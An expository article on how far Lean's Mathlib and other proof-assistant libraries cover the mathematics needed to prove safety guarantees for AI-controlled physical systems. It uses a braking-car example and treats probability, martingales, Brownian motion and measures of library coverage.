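# Gaps in formal mathematics libraries for specifying physical systems and AI behavior

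## Proof assistants, Mathlib and what a safety proof needs from them

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, a process called formalization. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). Mathematicians use them to check proofs that are too long or delicate for a referee, and engineers use them to prove that software behaves as it should. Some AI safety researchers want to go further and prove that a machine controlled by an AI system will not do certain kinds of harm. Their research programme is known as guaranteed safe AI.

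A proof like that has to cover speed, chance, sensors and neural networks as well as software, and each of these concepts must be defined in the proof assistant before the proof can use it. Such definitions are kept in libraries, which grew mostly out of pure mathematics. Some of the branches of mathematics that a safety proof needs are only partly developed in those libraries, scattered over separate projects, or missing.

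### Definitions, statements and proofs

Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026), a talk for newcomers to Lean, describes how a user proves a theorem. The user imports existing definitions and theorems from a library, writes a new statement, and builds its proof with tactics, which are small programs that construct pieces of proof. Once Lean has checked the proof, other proofs can use the theorem.

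Lean's home page has a short example about prime numbers. With the letters changed and the proof left off, it looks like this:

```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < p ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ d ∣ p

theorem exists_prime_factor :
  ∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n
```

By this definition, a natural number p is prime if p is greater than 1 and no number d between 1 and p divides it. The theorem is that for every number n greater than 1 there is a prime p that divides n. (∀ stands for "for every", ∃ for "there is", and the bar for "divides".) The proof takes a few more lines. If n is prime, it divides itself. Otherwise, n has a divisor between 1 and n, and a prime factor of that divisor also divides n. Without the definition, Lean would reject the theorem, even though it is true, because IsPrime would not refer to anything.

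Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b, c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Two lines of Lean seem to express this, and Lean accepts them as well-formed. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Any Lean expert would spot the mistake, and nobody could prove the false statement anyway.

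A specification says what a system must or must not do. If an engineer writes one that is too weak, the proof may be easy and the machine may still be dangerous. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended.

### The kernel and the axioms

Lean's soundness depends on its kernel, a small program that only checks proofs. Tactics can be elaborate and can contain mistakes, but according to Lean's reference manual these mistakes don't threaten soundness, because every tactic has to produce a complete proof in Lean's basic language, which the kernel then checks.

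Kernels have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture because a check was missing. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers pushed a fix an hour after they heard of the bug. The false proof had also passed an older version of an independent checker, through an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and says he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the first kernel missed. De Moura draws the opposite conclusion, because the false proof needed a different bug in each program to pass both, and one of those bugs had already been fixed.

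Lean's developers have since partly addressed the risk of a faulty kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who wrote con-leche, recounts that mathematicians turned to it when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026. A faulty kernel is therefore probably among the smaller worries for a safety proof. A wrong specification is a larger one, and extra kernels don't help with it.

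The kernel checks each step of a proof, but it accepts certain statements, called axioms, without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second makes objects equal once a user has decided to treat them as the same, as a clock treats 13 hours and 1 hour. The third, the axiom of choice, supplies a member of any collection known to be non-empty, but gives no method for finding it.

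Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Axioms and Computation* explains that a definition can use the axiom of choice to specify an object without giving a way to compute it. Lean requires such a definition to be marked "noncomputable". This hardly matters for a theorem about primes, but a brake controller has to run on a chip. If the theorem is about a noncomputable object, the program in the car is a different object, and somebody has to prove that the two agree.

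Users can also add their own axioms, so someone who needs a theorem that nobody has formalized can assume it and carry on. The risk is severe because one false axiom makes every statement provable. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual derives 2 = 5 from a false axiom in a single line. One Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. If it lists only the three standard axioms for a safety proof, no missing mathematics has been assumed as an extra axiom, although the theorem's statement can still include assumptions as hypotheses.

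Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, recall the known result that Lean's standard rules are free of contradiction exactly if the usual set theory, together with a long-studied assumption about very large infinite sets, is also free of contradiction.

### Why a library matters

Stating a theorem formally requires defining its terms first. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a theorem about compact metric spaces, which needs formal definitions of metrics, topological spaces and compactness, and the lemmas that connect them. When a library lacks those definitions, supplying them can take a lot of code. The Xena post describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, which in November 2026 rested on over 10,000 lines of code beyond the main library. That code states the conjecture without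 proving anything about it, and anyone who wants to be sure of the statement's meaning has to read the relevant parts.

Proofs depend on libraries just as much. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives the example of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard tool that users can cite from Mathlib instead of proving it again. When such tools are missing, people formalizing a theorem have to build them first. To formalize Carleson's theorem, a hard result about when a Fourier series adds up to the function it came from, 28 contributors wrote 35,000 to 40,000 lines of new Lean. According to Rothgang, this code includes many basics of harmonic analysis that would suit Mathlib.

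That main library is Mathlib, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017 from parts of Lean's core library. Hales put its size in October 2026 at nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. It is growing fast. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) counted 1.9 million lines in August 2025. The figures deserve some caution because, as Rothgang notes, Lean generates many of the definitions automatically.

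Mathlib is a single library by design. Any part of mathematics may be useful in combination with any other, so the parts have to fit together, and 28 maintainers decide what goes in. Downstream projects, which build on Mathlib but are not part of it, do not have to meet these requirements, so two of them may define the same notion in incompatible ways.

Mathlib is also written mainly by and for mathematicians. In Lean Community's *Mathlib's values*, the maintainers say that they make almost no effort to keep definitions computable and that they want definitions to be as general as possible. Mathlib's calculus, for example, also works over the p-adic numbers, which matter in number theory but hardly at all in engineering. This generality doesn't harm engineers, because a theorem about all such number systems also covers the real numbers. The problem is more that topics engineers need get less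 attention. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *CSLib*, observe that labelled transition systems do not naturally fall within Mathlib's scope. These are a classic way to describe machines that move from state to state, and are used in hardware design, control and machine learning. Their omission is part of the reason the group is building a separate library for computer science.

Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate school mathematics and selected research topics, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Rammal and colleagues find that algebra and category theory are well represented but that there are large gaps in differential geometry and partial differential equations. Lean's own page about Mathlib is more optimistic and says that the foundations organizations need for cryptography, scientific computing or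 AI safety verification are likely already there, ready to use. This may well be right for proofs about software alone, but it is much less obvious for proofs about machines in the physical world, partly because of the gaps that Rammal and colleagues name.

Any report of a gap also needs a date. In August 2026 Rothgang showed a list of 23 well-known theorems and said that, as far as he knew, only three still lacked a formal proof in any system, including Fermat's Last Theorem. On September 4 Anthropic announced that its AI system had formalized that theorem.

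### Isabelle, Rocq and the walls between systems

People also formalize mathematics in proof assistants other than Lean. Isabelle's users collect their work in the Archive of Formal Proofs, which held 4.8 million lines in August 2025. About half of its articles are about analyzing and verifying particular algorithms. Rocq's users rely on several separate libraries. One of these, Mathematical Components, has 150,000 lines and comes from the community that formalized the four-colour theorem.

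It is hard to use a theorem from one proof assistant in another, partly because the systems are built on different logics. *The internals of Lean* (van Doorn, 2024) places Isabelle, as most people use it, in simple type theory, and Lean and Rocq in dependent type theory, a richer language in which the type of one object can depend on another object. For example, a curved surface has a different tangent space at each point. Dependent types express this directly, while a user of simple type theory has to encode it some other way.

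Even a shared logic would not be enough, because a theorem depends on the definitions it uses. Suppose that a Rocq library and Mathlib each define the derivative. A translated theorem about Rocq's derivative is still about Rocq's derivative, and someone has to prove that the two definitions match before anyone can combine it with Mathlib's results. The same goes for every other term in the statement. This is little work for a single theorem about whole numbers, but for a theory of random processes, with hundreds of definitions that build on one another, it may take as much work as starting again.

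### A car that must stop

A small example shows what a safety proof would need from a proof assistant and Mathlib. A car drives straight towards an obstacle. A sensor measures the remaining distance, with some random error in each reading. Many times a second, a small neural network takes the reading and the car's speed and chooses the brake force. The specification might be that if the car starts no faster than a given speed and no closer than a given distance, it stops before reaching the obstacle with at least a given probability, very close to 1.

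Engineers have proved impressive things about programs. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took over 20 person-years and, with its specification, about 480,000 lines in Isabelle, by the count of Barrett and colleagues. But that was a proof about software. The car's specification mentions the road as well, and it draws on several kinds of mathematics:

- **Motion.** The brake force changes the car's speed and the speed changes its position, so the claim needs differential equations, along with some way to describe a computer that steps in at intervals while the car keeps moving.
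- **Chance.** The sensor's errors are random and keep coming, so the claim needs probability theory for whole sequences of events that unfold over time.
- **The network.** The brake force comes out of a long calculation with numbers fixed in training, so the proof needs limits on what that calculation can produce for every reading the sensor might deliver.
- **Computer arithmetic.** The car's processor rounds almost every number it handles, so the proof has to show that the rounding errors stay too small to matter.

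Motion and the sensor's errors belong to the world model, the mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system acts. The network and its arithmetic belong to the description of the system itself. In the car, they form one loop. A random reading goes into the network, the processor rounds the network's output, the rounded force enters the equation of motion, and the new position determines what the sensor measures next. The specification therefore has to cover all of them in one statement, using the same definitions of the real numbers and probability throughout. If the necessary theory of motion were only in Isabelle, the probability theory only in Mathlib and the theory of rounding only in Rocq, an engineer could not state the car's claim in any of the three.

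## How library coverage is measured

An engineer who wanted to prove the car's claim would first have to find out which proof assistant has the most of the mathematics the proof needs. People have often compared proof assistants using a list of 100 theorems. Freek Wiedijk, a Dutch computer scientist, records which systems have a proof of each one on his web page *Formalizing 100 Theorems*. When he last changed the page, on November 1, 2026, it listed all 100 as formalized in at least one system. The list covers very little of the mathematics needed for the car's claim, so this result doesn't show that the libraries are nearly complete.

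### Wiedijk's 100 theorems

Wiedijk took the theorems from "The Hundred Greatest Theorems", a list that Paul and Jack Abad drew up in 1999. A 2023 set of slides about the proof assistant ACL2, also titled *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, quotes the Abads' three criteria: the theorem's place in the literature, the quality of its proof and the unexpectedness of its result. The criteria do not include usefulness. Wiedijk calls the list "rather arbitrary" and most of its theorems rather elementary.

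Wiedijk is also relaxed about what counts as proving a theorem. In the discussion that Bailey (2024) opened in *1000-plus theorems project*, Kevin Buzzard recalls that Wiedijk left this vague on purpose, because he didn't want to tell people who had done real work that it was technically the wrong thing. Some entries therefore meet a loose standard. As Buzzard remembers it, Isabelle's version of the Pythagorean theorem more or less defines distance by the Pythagorean formula, which leaves little to prove. The isoperimetric theorem, that a circle encloses the largest area for its perimeter, has versions in every higher dimension, but at the end of 2025 the only proof on the page covered the flat, two-dimensional case.

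David A. Wheeler, who tracks Metamath's progress on the list, notes that people use it to judge proof assistants, "rightly or wrongly". He reports that in April 2020 HOL Light scored 86, Isabelle 83, Metamath 74, Coq 70, Mizar 69 and Lean 29. Mizar had reached only 71 by June 2025. Lean had 80 in November 2024, according to the thread *Remaining 100 theorems* (Commelin, 2024). When someone there remarked that Lean had overtaken Coq, the mathematician Patrick Massot asked people not to brag about "a non-event about an absurd list".

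Wiedijk ranks the systems by score, and Lean is now first, ahead of HOL Light and Isabelle. Isabelle already had 89 theorems in 2023, so Lean must have at least 89 today. The Xena post *FLT* (2026) reports that Fermat's Last Theorem was the last theorem on his list to be formalized in any system.

The table below sorts the 100 theorems by subject. Some could go under two headings (the area of a circle could be geometry or calculus), so the larger counts are approximate.

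| Field | Theorems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 24 | Infinitude of primes, Fermat's Last Theorem |
| Geometry | 21 | Pythagorean theorem, Ceva's theorem |
| Calculus, series and topology | 20 | Taylor's theorem, Fourier series |
| Algebra | 12 | Solution of the cubic, Sylow's theorem |
| Combinatorics | 10 | Four-colour theorem, Ramsey's theorem |
| Logic and set theory | 7 | Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
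| Probability | 6 | Central limit theorem, birthday problem |
| Differential equations | 0 | |
| Control | 0 | |
| Optimization | 0 | |
| Rounding error | 0 | |

Even the six theorems on probability are only partly relevant to the car. The ballot and birthday problems are counting exercises, and Buffon's needle is about the chance that a dropped needle crosses a line. The laws of large numbers and the central limit theorem describe what happens to the average of many random quantities. The Fair Games Theorem is probably the most relevant, because it deals with chance that unfolds over time, as the errors of the car's sensor do. It shows that, under certain conditions, no rule for when to stop playing can make a fair game profitable.

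The zeros need a small qualification because the isoperimetric theorem solves one optimization problem, though it offers no general method, and work on differential equations or rounding error uses Taylor's theorem. Still, a library could contain all 100 theorems and no proof that any differential equation has a solution.

Wiedijk also lists 41 theorems that people have complained are missing. They include the Black–Scholes formula, which prices a financial option by assuming the underlying share's price moves randomly in continuous time, and Stokes' theorem, which physicists use for electromagnetism and fluid flow. But nobody seems to have complained about missing theorems on control or rounding error.

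A rising score can be just as uninformative. Of the 20 theorems that Lean lacked in November 2024, 11 are geometry and one is probability, by the sorting above. Johan Commelin took the amount of school geometry remaining as a sign that the list is "quite disconnected from modern maths".

The list was still useful. Joseph Myers, who contributes geometry to Mathlib, points out that in the early days any proof of any item helped to show what formalization could do. Proving the listed theorems also produced general results that other proofs could use. By Wheeler's count, the listed theorems that Metamath had in June 2016 drew on 12,151 of the 28,366 theorems in its library, and most of those 12,151 were general results of this kind.

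### Other lists, and lines of code

Mathlib's own checklist comes closer to what an engineer needs. Massot (2020) proposed it in *Undergraduate math list*, partly because the existing overview of Mathlib did not show what was missing. The checklist aims for "all of undergraduate mathematics", a goal people can roughly agree on, because a list of everything missing would never end. Its topics come from the French curriculum, which includes a good deal of applied mathematics.

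As a result, this checklist shows gaps that Wiedijk's list can't. In January 2026 the Lean community's *Missing undergraduate mathematics in mathlib* still included the following:

- **Differential equations:** systems of linear equations, and the theorem that lets an engineer judge whether an equilibrium is stable from a linear approximation.
- **Numerical analysis:** Euler's method for solving a differential equation step by step, Newton's method with its rate of convergence, and error estimates for numerical integration.
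- **Probability:** the central limit theorem and the weak law of large numbers.

All of these are standard material for second- or third-year students, and the car's claim could use most of them. But volunteers update the checklist by hand, so an item can stay on it after somebody has proved it. An entry is therefore a good reason to look for a gap, not proof that one exists.

In 2024 Mario Carneiro, one of Mathlib's founders, also thought the undergraduate list was nearing the end of its useful life, because a benchmark is more useful when libraries have done 20% of it than when they have done over 90%. He thought the list would look unfair to other systems too, since Lean's users had been working towards it for years.

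He preferred a newer and much longer list, the 1000+ theorems project. It takes its entries from Wikipedia's list of theorems and, according to UniMath's *Wikipedia's list of theorems*, aims to record proofs in six systems: Isabelle, HOL Light, Rocq, Lean, Metamath and Mizar. According to Broshi (2026), in *TODO lists*, 981 items remained for Lean in February 2026. Comparisons between systems are risky because the records for most systems other than Lean were still very incomplete in November 2025.

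The project's list also reflects Wikipedia's conventions. In Bailey's thread, Alex Meiburg noticed that the list omitted Markov's inequality, apparently because its name lacks the word "theorem". The inequality limits how often a non-negative random quantity can be far above its average, which makes it an obvious first tool for proofs about sensor errors. Rothgang estimated in 2025 that about 900 named theorems were missing in this way.

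Meiburg found a different problem with the universal approximation theorem, which is on the list. Roughly, the theorem is that neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes. But researchers prove a separate version for each kind of network, so there is no single theorem to tick off. An engineer would have to check whether a proof covers the kind of network in the car.

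Lists of theorems may be the wrong way to measure coverage. *What is not yet in mathlib?* (Wang, 2025) argues that most mathematicians ask which definitions they need, not which named theorem they used. Wang suggested a matching list of 1,000 definitions. Buzzard worried that a careless version, with definitions that nobody cares about, would do more harm than good. He added in Broshi's thread that Mathlib's maintainers can't agree on a list of what they want, because some of them don't want what others consider missing. A topic can therefore be absent from Mathlib by choice.

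Some researchers have written a list for their own field, the *Top 100 Quantum Theorems*, which grew out of a 2025 meeting on the island of Heligoland. Its compilers call it "equally arbitrary" and plan a leaderboard by proof assistant. Such a list still directs people to a subject that the general lists leave out, and control engineers could write one too.

Lines of code are easier to count than theorems but are probably an even worse measure of coverage. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and is not yet in a form that Mathlib's maintainers would accept.

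### Ceva's theorem

All of these measures depend on what it means for Lean to "have" a theorem. A dispute over a piece of school geometry shows how much room there is for disagreement. Take a triangle ABC and a point on each side: D on BC, E on CA and F on AB. Ceva's theorem says that the lines AD, BE and CF meet in a single point exactly if

(AF / FB) · (BD / DC) · (CE / EA) = 1.

At the end of 2025, Boris Alexeev saw this theorem among those still missing for Lean. He had Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, prove it, and then tried to add the proof to the records. He found out that people had already proved it in Lean many times, at least once more than four years earlier (Alexeev 2025, *100 theorems*). None of these proofs had made it into Mathlib. Myers had objected to one of them in 2024 because it covered only triangles in a plane, although most of the argument works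 for similar figures in any number of dimensions.

The version of Ceva's theorem then under review for Mathlib was so general that it did not mention distances. This baffled Alexeev, who had asked several mathematicians and looked up about 20 statements of the theorem online, all of them about distances. Myers replied that the theorem belongs to affine geometry, which can compare lengths along one line but has no overall notion of distance, and that the familiar version follows almost immediately from the general one. He is probably right about the mathematics, but until someone writes down the derivation, a user who needs the familiar version has to know that it follows and how to derive it.

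They also disagreed about whether a proof outside Mathlib should count. Myers would group such proofs with unfinished work, because Lean and Mathlib keep changing and a proof that nobody updates will probably stop working. Chris Henson thought this went too far, since a proof tied to fixed versions of Lean and Mathlib ought to remain valid. Myers then qualified the claim, saying that the proof is complete but the project is not.

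He also compared two ways to measure the value of formalized theorems. Suppose N theorems are in Mathlib and M are in separate projects. If each theorem is valuable only by itself, the total value is N + M. If the value lies in using theorems together, a better measure is the number of pairs within the library, N(N − 1)/2, which doesn't depend on M. With 80 theorems in Mathlib and 10 outside, the first measure is 90 and the second is 3,160. Moving the 10 into Mathlib leaves the first measure at 90 but adds 845 pairs to the second.

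The pair count surely exaggerates, since most pairs of theorems are unrelated. Alexeev also had a fair point that outside proofs are worth having, if only to confirm that a result is correct or to show others that Mathlib's definitions are good enough to prove it. For the car, though, Myers's measure is more relevant, because separate projects built on different versions of Mathlib would be hard to combine in a single proof.

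### Four steps of coverage

A yes-or-no count hides these differences. It is more informative to ask how far a branch of mathematics has come in a given system, on a scale of four steps:

1. **It can be stated.** The library has the definitions that the branch's main theorems need. In November 2024 Mathlib could not state Stokes' theorem in its usual general form, because it had no differential forms, the objects that the theorem is about. Lean's public benchmark for AI systems, lean-eval, asks for problems that have got this far: people can state them mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup.
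2. **A separate project has proved the main theorems.** Lean's proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out, reached this step in April 2024. Seven months later, Alex Kontorovich, who leads the project, still expected the clean-up for Mathlib to take quite a bit more time. Lean Pool, an archive of finished projects, keeps such work up to date, but most of its projects remain independent of each other.
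3. **The theorems are in a shared library.** People maintain them together, with one set of definitions, so that a single proof can use all of them. Mathlib is the main example for Lean, and the AI-written library Tau Ceti, which builds on it, has the same aim.
4. **The branch is usable with automation and computation.** Tactics deal with the routine steps, and programs can calculate actual numbers whose correctness the proof assistant checks.

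A branch can be in Mathlib for years without reaching the last step. In his talk *What's missing in Mathlib?*, Kudryashov (2024) asked for a tactic to work out how a function behaves near a limit, and said that Isabelle already had something similar. Limits were therefore at step 3 in Lean and further along in Isabelle, so any grade on this scale applies to one system at one date.

The car's equations of motion and random errors have to be at step 3, in the same library, before anyone can sensibly combine them. The network and the processor's arithmetic have to be at step 4, because the network has thousands of trained numbers, too many to work through by hand.

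## Probability and stochastic processes

A proof about the car needs probabilities for whole sequences of sensor errors. The sensor readings come one at a time, and Mathlib now has most of the theory for that case. For random disturbances that act continuously, such as gusts of wind, an engineer has to turn to separate Lean projects, and parts of the theory are still missing.

### From events to martingales

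Probability theory starts with a set of possible outcomes, a collection of events, and a measure that gives each event a probability. For the car, an outcome could be the complete list of sensor errors on one drive. A random variable assigns a value to each outcome, such as the car's distance from the obstacle at the tenth reading. It has to be measurable, meaning that a condition like "the distance is below five meters" must pick out one of the events in the collection. Mathematicians take measurability for granted on paper, but Lean users have to supply it as a separate hypothesis. In *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*, Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025) found this so tedious that they added a definition to Mathlib that states a variable's measurability and distribution together.

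Conditional expectation is the average of a random variable given partial information. For example, the expected distance at the eleventh reading, given the first ten, depends on the values of those ten, so it is also a random variable.

A Markov kernel gives a probability distribution for each current state. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) uses a weather example in which the next day is good with probability 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad one. Composing the kernel with itself gives the forecast for two days ahead, which after a good day is good weather with probability 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.72. With two states, any such table of numbers is a kernel. When the state is a distance or a speed, the probabilities must also depend measurably on the state, and most of the formal work comes from this requirement. Degenne's part of Mathlib's kernel theory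 has about 10,000 lines. Mathlib also uses kernels to define independence and sub-Gaussian variables, which concentration inequalities for learning rely on.

The Mathlib name *IsMarkovKernel* is misleading. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) warns that it means only that the kernel's values are probability distributions, not that the future depends on the past only through the present.

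Describing a random process over time also requires a record of what an observer knows at each moment. Mathematicians call this growing record a filtration, and a process is adapted if the record up to any time determines its value at that time. Mathlib's *Martingales* defines a martingale as an adapted process with finite means whose expected later value, given the present record, equals its present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the usual example. In a supermartingale the expected later value is at most the present value, and in a submartingale at least the present value.

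These definitions allow any ordered set of times, including continuous time. The theorems were narrower as of 2025, when Degenne and Rothgang's *Lean for PDEs* listed Mathlib's martingales as "discrete time". The theorems include Doob's convergence theorems, which give conditions under which a martingale converges to a limit. Keskin (2024) proved Doob's first convergence theorem in Isabelle, mostly by following the Lean proofs.

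### One distribution over whole histories

A kernel describes a single step, but "the car never hits the obstacle" is a claim about every step. For finitely many steps, multiplying the step probabilities is enough. After a good day, the chance of a good day followed by a bad one is 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16. Multiplication fails for infinite histories because each individual history has probability zero.

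If for every n a kernel maps the history up to step n to the distribution of the next state, then by the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem each starting state has exactly one distribution over infinite histories that agrees with the product of the kernels on every finite stretch. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) describes the Lean proof, which is now part of Mathlib.

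The proof begins with events that depend on only finitely many steps, whose probabilities the kernels already determine. Carathéodory's extension theorem extends these probabilities to all other events, provided that whenever a shrinking sequence of finite-step events has no history in common, their probabilities shrink to zero. Suppose the probabilities in such a sequence all stay above some positive number ε. Then there is a first state from which every event in the sequence still has probability at least ε. From there, the same reasoning gives a second state, then a third, and so on. Together these states form a history that belongs to every event in the sequence, which contradicts the assumption that there was none.

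The theorem puts no conditions on the state spaces, and each kernel may use the entire history, so it also covers a controller that remembers earlier readings. Most of the difficulty in Lean came from notation. In Lean, (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) are different types, though on paper both are written X × Y × Z, so Marion had to write out the conversions between them. Johannes Hölzl had already proved the theorem in Isabelle by 2017. His version requires the same state space at every step, which avoids many of these conversions, but Marion considers the Lean version more practical for building Markov chains.

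Continuous time has no next step, so it needs a different theorem. Kolmogorov's extension theorem starts from a joint distribution for every finite set of times. These distributions must be consistent. For example, dropping one o'clock from the joint distribution for noon, one o'clock and two o'clock must give the joint distribution for noon and two o'clock. If the state spaces are reasonable, as the real numbers are, exactly one distribution over all histories matches these joint distributions. However, each event it covers depends on at most countably many times. Whether a path is continuous depends on its values at all times, so the theorem alone cannot show that an object moves without jumping.

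### Markov chains and decision processes

Using the same kernel at every step produces a Markov chain. Isabelle has had a general theory of these chains for years, thanks largely to Hölzl. The theory includes Markov decision processes, in which an agent chooses an action at each step and the distribution of the next state depends on both the current state and the action. Fixing the agent's policy turns the decision process into an ordinary chain. A safety claim about an AI agent might cover one trained policy or every policy the agent could follow.

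A less general theory is sometimes easier to use. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026), an Isabelle project from November, avoids infinite histories. To find the chance of reaching a target, it adds up the probabilities of the finite paths that end there. None of these paths is the beginning of another, so the sum counts nothing twice. In the weather example, the chance of ever seeing a bad day after a good one is 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.8² · 0.2 + …, which adds up to 1. Proving that such sums converge took more time than any other part of the project. The method suits questions about reaching a target, but a claim that a machine returns to a safe state infinitely often would still need the general theory.

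*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* builds chains in Lean from Mathlib's kernels and the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. It uses them to prove that Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of its actions from experience, converges with probability 1 when there are finitely many states.

### A one-percent bound

Martingales already allow one useful kind of safety proof. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge. At each step it moves one pace away from the edge with probability 2/3 and one pace towards it with probability 1/3. If it reaches the edge, it falls and stays down. Give the robot a risk score of (1/2)^d when it is d paces from the edge, so that the score is 1 when it falls. The expected score after the next step is

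2/3 · (1/2)^(d+1) + 1/3 · (1/2)^(d−1) = (1/2)^d.

The score is therefore a martingale, and so also a supermartingale. A robot that starts seven paces from the edge has an initial score of 1/128, slightly below 0.01. Its chance of ever falling is at most 1/128, however long it walks.

The general claim is that if a nonnegative supermartingale M starts with mean 0.01 and is at least 1 whenever the system is unsafe, the chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most 0.01. In Lean the statement could look like this:

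```
theorem ever_unsafe_le
    (hM : Supermartingale M ℱ μ)
    (hpos : ∀ n ω, 0 ≤ M n ω)
    (hstart : μ[M 0] = 0.01)
    (hbad : ∀ n ω, ω ∈ Unsafe n → 1 ≤ M n ω) :
    μ {ω | ∃ n, ω ∈ Unsafe n} ≤ ENNReal.ofReal 0.01
```

Here μ is the probability measure, ℱ the filtration and ω an outcome. *Supermartingale* requires every mean to be finite, which matters because Mathlib's usual integral is 0 when the true value is infinite.

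This is a case of Ville's inequality from 1939. Ramdas, in *Proof of Ville's inequality*, derives it from two theorems, optional stopping and the convergence of supermartingales. With a time limit, optional stopping is enough:

1. Choose a time limit n. Stop the process when M first reaches 1, or at time n if that hasn't happened.
2. By the optional stopping theorem, the mean of M at the moment of stopping is at most its mean at the start, 0.01.
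3. If M reached 1 by time n, its stopped value is at least 1. Otherwise it is at least 0. The chance that M reached 1 by time n is therefore at most 0.01.
4. As n grows, the event "M reached 1 by time n" grows towards the event "M ever reaches 1". The probabilities converge too, so the limit is also at most 0.01. The system is unsafe only when M is at least 1, which completes the proof.

Mathlib supplies the definitions, the theorem for step 2 and the general facts about measures for steps 3 and 4, but the user has to combine them. Mathlib's *Optional stopping theorem (fair game theorem)* covers submartingales, so the user has to apply it to −M, which is a submartingale. Doob's maximal inequality, in the same file, doesn't apply because it requires a nonnegative submartingale, and −M is negative wherever M is positive. The inequality also bounds the probability by the process's final value,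 but a safety proof needs a bound by the initial value. The remaining work is probably about a page of Lean.

It is much harder to find a suitable M for a real machine and prove that its expected value never rises. For the car, this means checking an inequality that includes the neural network's output, for every combination of distance and speed. But the check only has to cover a single step, and the bound then holds for the whole future.

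The bound can also be loose when M overshoots the threshold, for example by jumping from 0.5 to 3. Ramdas's version of the inequality divides the bound by the average overshoot. The robot on the ledge moves one pace at a time and can reach the edge only with a score of exactly 1, so its chance of falling is exactly 1/128.

### Brownian motion

Brownian motion is the standard model of noise that acts at every instant. It is a continuous random path that starts at 0. Its change over any interval of length t has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance t, and its changes over separate intervals are independent. Most of the work by Degenne and colleagues went into proving that such a process exists.

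They first needed normal distributions in several dimensions, which Mathlib lacked. The covariance of the positions at times s and t must equal the smaller of s and t. This is also the length of the overlap between the intervals from 0 to s and from 0 to t, and the team used this fact to show that the covariances never imply a negative variance. Kolmogorov's theorem then gave a process with the right distributions but possibly jumps.

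To remove the jumps, the team used the Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem. In its simplest form, it applies to a process X if, for some positive p and M and some q greater than 1,

E|X_s − X_t|^p ≤ M |s − t|^q

at all times s and t. It then gives a process with continuous paths that equals X at each time with probability 1. For Brownian motion the fourth power is enough, because its mean is 3(t − s)², so p = 4 and q = 2. Higher powers show that the paths are smoother than this case alone implies.

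The team chose a recent, more general version of the theorem and found a gap in its published proof. The theorem was stated for every positive p, but one step of the proof worked only for p ≥ 1, so they added the missing case. They also proved that Brownian motion starts afresh at any fixed time, independently of its past. They did not prove the stronger result that it starts afresh at suitable random times, such as the moment a vehicle first leaves its lane, or that Brownian motion is a martingale, and left both for later.

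In December 2025 the team was still moving its work into Mathlib. According to Coelho's *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026), by November 2026 Mathlib had Gaussian measures and the definition of pre-Brownian motion, which has the distributions of Brownian motion but not necessarily continuous paths. Brownian motion itself was still in the team's separate package. Some proofs in that package were unfinished, but Coelho's results don't depend on them. Isabelle has had Kolmogorov's extension theorem since 2012 and the Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem since 2025, but its construction of Brownian motion still looked unfinished to Degenne and colleagues in late 2025.

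### Itô calculus

Ordinary calculus does not work on Brownian paths because they are too rough. Divide the time from 0 to t into n equal pieces and add up the squares of the path's changes. For a smooth path the sum would shrink to zero as n grows. For Brownian motion it approaches t, with a mean squared error of exactly 2t²/n. These squares leave an extra term in the chain rule, which is known as Itô's formula:

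f(B_T) − f(B_0) = ∫ f′(B) dB + ½ ∫ f″(B) dt,

where both integrals run from 0 to T. With f(x) = x² and a path that starts at 0, for instance, the integral of B with respect to itself is ½(B_T² − T), and ordinary calculus would miss the −T.

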